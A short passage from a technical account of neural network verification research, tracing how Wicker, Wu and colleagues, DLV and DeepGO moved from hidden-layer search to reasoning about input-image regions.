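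Wicker, Wu and their colleagues dropped the search through hidden layers, and their theorems and experiments all concern the input image. Z3 therefore no longer has to find an image behind each hidden activation, and nobody has to judge what a list of hidden values shows. Xiaowei Huang's talk *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* still presented the game as a way to verify a single layer within DLV's layer-by-layer scheme. DeepGO also drops the features and the fixed steps, and keeps only the idea of deciding about a whole region from a finite number of tests.
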